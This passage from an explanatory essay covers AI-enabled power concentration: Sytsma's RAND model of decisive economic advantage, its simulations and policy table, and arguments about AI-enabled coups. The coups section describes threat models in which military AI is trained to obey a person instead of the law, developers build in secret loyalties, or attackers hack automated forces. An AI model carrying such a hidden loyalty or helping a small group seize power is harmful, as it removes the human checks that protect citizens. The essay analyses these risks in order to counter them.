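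A single company would find it harder to outgrow the world. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings, while everyone else has $400 trillion. If its machines could build copies of themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Forethought estimates that just after AI matches human abilities, the rate would be closer to one doubling a year, so the company would need almost nine years to overtake everyone else. A monopoly on AI would be unlikely to last that long, though the company might have better odds if its AI were already far beyond human level.

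### Decisive economic advantage

Diffusion narrows a lead while growth widens it, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models both together. A *decisive economic advantage* is a self-reinforcing lead that grows until the follower can no longer close the gap by its own efforts. The model assumes that AI can completely replace human workers.

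Sytsma follows a leading and a following bloc. Let $x$ be the gap in the quality of their AI and $z$ the gap in how widely they use it. When hardware is plentiful, and after any initial head start has ended, the gaps change as follows:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \lambda_x x + \beta z, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \rho x + \lambda_z z$$

The number $\lambda_x$ is negative if imitation closes the gap in quality, and positive if better AI helps the leader build still better AI. $\lambda_z$ is always negative, because the follower gradually catches up in its use of AI. Wider use of AI also provides data that improve it, at a rate $\beta$, and better AI gets more use, at a rate $\rho$. The gaps are logarithms, so doubling a gap turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one.

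A lead can grow in this model even if AI does not improve itself. Suppose the gaps $x$ and $z$ are equal, each would shrink by 20% a year on its own, and each adds 30% of its size to the other every year. Both then grow by about 10% a year. A bloc that started with 10% more income would have twice the follower's income after 20 years and 100 times as much after 39. If each gap added only 10% of its size to the other, both would shrink and the follower would catch up. Without self-improvement, the lead grows when $\beta\rho$ is greater than $\lambda_x\lambda_z$.

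Scarce hardware can slow the leader down because AI runs on chips. But a richer bloc can also buy more hardware, which lets it use more AI, learn more and become richer still, an effect Sytsma calls a hardware moat.

Nobody knows these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing them at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3 to 24 months. In about 20% of the simulations, the two blocs converged. Between 39% and 62% reached a hundredfold gap in income within 20 years, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investment responded. In the rest, the gap was still growing after 20 years, but the leader was only about 30% richer on average.

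### What the simulations can show

These percentages depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The most important range is the one for $\lambda_x$, which is drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. Sytsma acknowledges that any positive value makes the gap diverge. Positive values make up 62.5% of the range, so the choice of range alone makes more than 60% of the simulations diverge.

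Self-improving AI (a positive $\lambda_x$) was present in 96% of the simulations that reached a hundredfold gap. About 2,500 of the 4,000 simulations should have had it, and 1,942 of those, or roughly 78%, reached that gap. Only 82 of the 1,500 or so without it did, or about 5%, and all but two of those depended on a hardware moat. The model therefore gives much stronger reason to worry about extreme gaps if AI can improve itself.

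The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma assumes that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the extra speed would become a lasting gap between the blocs. The last assumption is largely a guess. If a tenth of the extra speed became a lasting gap, the limit would be about 0.21. If the limit were 0.10, a quarter of simulations would include self-improvement, and about 40% would converge instead of 20%.

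The model also assumes that followers do not copy more as they fall further behind. Sytsma notes that if they did, some gaps that grow forever in the model would level off at a large size. The model has only two blocs, so weaker countries can't change sides or form new alliances. Austria and Prussia did both during the wars against Napoleon.

### Acting late

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader had five times its income. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains and slows its research. The other, "ecosystem containment", keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of cases in which each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20, among simulations that would otherwise have reached it:

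| Policy | Strength | With self-improvement | Without self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

When AI improves itself, late action almost always fails. Strong denial would work about a quarter of the time if the follower began much earlier, when the leader was only slightly ahead. Self-improvement also leaves the follower less time. Sytsma's summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about ten years with self-improvement and 14.5 without.

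Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results support this fairly well when AI improves itself, but less clearly when it doesn't. Without self-improvement, strong denial still worked 93% of the time at a fivefold gap, three times as often as weak denial, and starting strong denial earlier made little difference. The last column covers only about 80 simulations, and some of the gaps counted as prevented may only have been delayed beyond year 20.

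The follower may not be able to carry out such a policy. By the time the leader has five times its income, the follower has fewer customers and suppliers to withhold. The model assumes the policy works as intended and addresses only whether it is strong enough. Denial would be most practical for a follower that controlled something the leader could not replace quickly, such as the machines for making advanced chips.

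### Rulers without supporters

All these models treat a firm or country as a single actor, but someone has to control it. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators depend on many other people, because they need soldiers to use force and civil servants to govern. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that states rely on most citizens to pay taxes and obey the law without constant coercion. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay, and workers can strike, which limits what any ruler can do.

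AI could weaken these limits by doing work that people do now. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. If AI could do most of that work, a small group could carry out projects this large without persuading so many people to help.

A plot that needs fewer people would also be easier to keep secret. Suppose that 1% of people would expose an illegal plot if asked to join, and that one such person is enough to stop it. A plot that needs 1,000 people would then have about a 0.004% chance of staying secret, while one that needs 20 would have an 82% chance. Real conspirators choose people they trust, but they can't be certain of anyone's loyalty.

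AI systems that followed instructions would not free ride, demand a share of the prize or turn on their allies after winning, as human recruits might. Ten people with a million such systems could therefore have the strength of a very large group while each kept a tenth of the prize.

This matters most in the military. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that automated armed forces could make coups more likely. 80,000 Hours describes how a small group might control them: a head of state could have military AI trained to obey a person instead of the law, a developer could build in a secret loyalty, or an attacker could hack the systems. Unlike most ways of fighting, hacking can let an attacker use the enemy's weapons instead of destroying them, so a successful hacker could grow stronger with almost no losses, whereas the winner of a Lanchester battle loses fighters.

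A ruler who had won power in this way might also find it easier to keep. Strikes matter because employers need workers, and uprisings matter because governments need soldiers, who may sympathise with the crowd. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI replaced workers and soldiers, strikes and uprisings would have little force. Governments would also depend less on taxing their citizens' wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that when a state doesn't need to tax its people, they take less part in politics, and the state can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal.

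This argument does not require AI to replace everyone. Small forces have sometimes seized power without AI by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. Their success depended less on having many active supporters than on whether others resisted. AI would change the outcome only if it could also overcome the people who could otherwise stop a takeover, or convince them that resistance was hopeless.

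AI might not be loyal to a ruler either. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because a ruler can't threaten a program with prison as he can an official, and because citizens who lose their jobs to AI may become more rebellious. The first reason is stronger than the second, since unemployed citizens are dangerous to a ruler only if they can still act against him. A ruler who fears that AI systems will disobey may hesitate to give them weapons.

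Copies of one AI model are also likely to behave alike. If developers trained a model to refuse illegal orders, a ruler who gave such an order to a million copies might face a million refusals at once, more than he would be likely to face from any human army. But whoever controlled the training could remove that refusal from every copy.

### Rivals, chips and the law

A powerful group may still lose its power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration of power alone is not permanent disempowerment, so anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why the ways of correcting the concentration would fail.

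80,000 Hours argues that almost everyone, including most people who are powerful today, would lose if one small group took control. This gives rivals a reason to combine against such a group, though states facing a dominant power have often united late or not at all. Accelerating growth would make it harder to unite in time, because the danger is hard to see at first. In the example of a country that starts with 60% of world output, half of the available time has passed when its share reaches 67%.

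AI developers depend on a shared supply of chips, and any of several suppliers could cut off a dangerous leader, which would give its rivals more time. The leader would keep the chips it had, but its share of the world's compute would shrink as others bought more. If it had 15% and the total tripled in a year, as it did in 2025, its share would fall to 5%. A cutoff would be much less effective against a leader whose AI was improving quickly through better software alone. Suppliers would also have to give up sales, and Anthropic's rivals have so far preferred to rent it their chips.

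Weaker groups could also withhold things that AI companies need. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers and artists bargain together over the use of their work in AI, and that governments clarify that antitrust law allows this. Such a coalition would have to prevent free riding, since a newspaper that made a separate deal could be paid while others withheld their work. Its bargaining power would decline if AI companies needed less human writing.

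The law could stop a group before it became too strong to challenge. Regulators can block mergers, tax the gains from automation and require outside audits for secret loyalties. 80,000 Hours also suggests giving legislators and auditors access to the most capable AI, and building data centres in several democracies so that no single government controls them all. But a more powerful regulator could become the group that takes control. People also have to enforce the law. A court can order a president to leave office, but police or soldiers have to carry out the order, and AI could take over their jobs.
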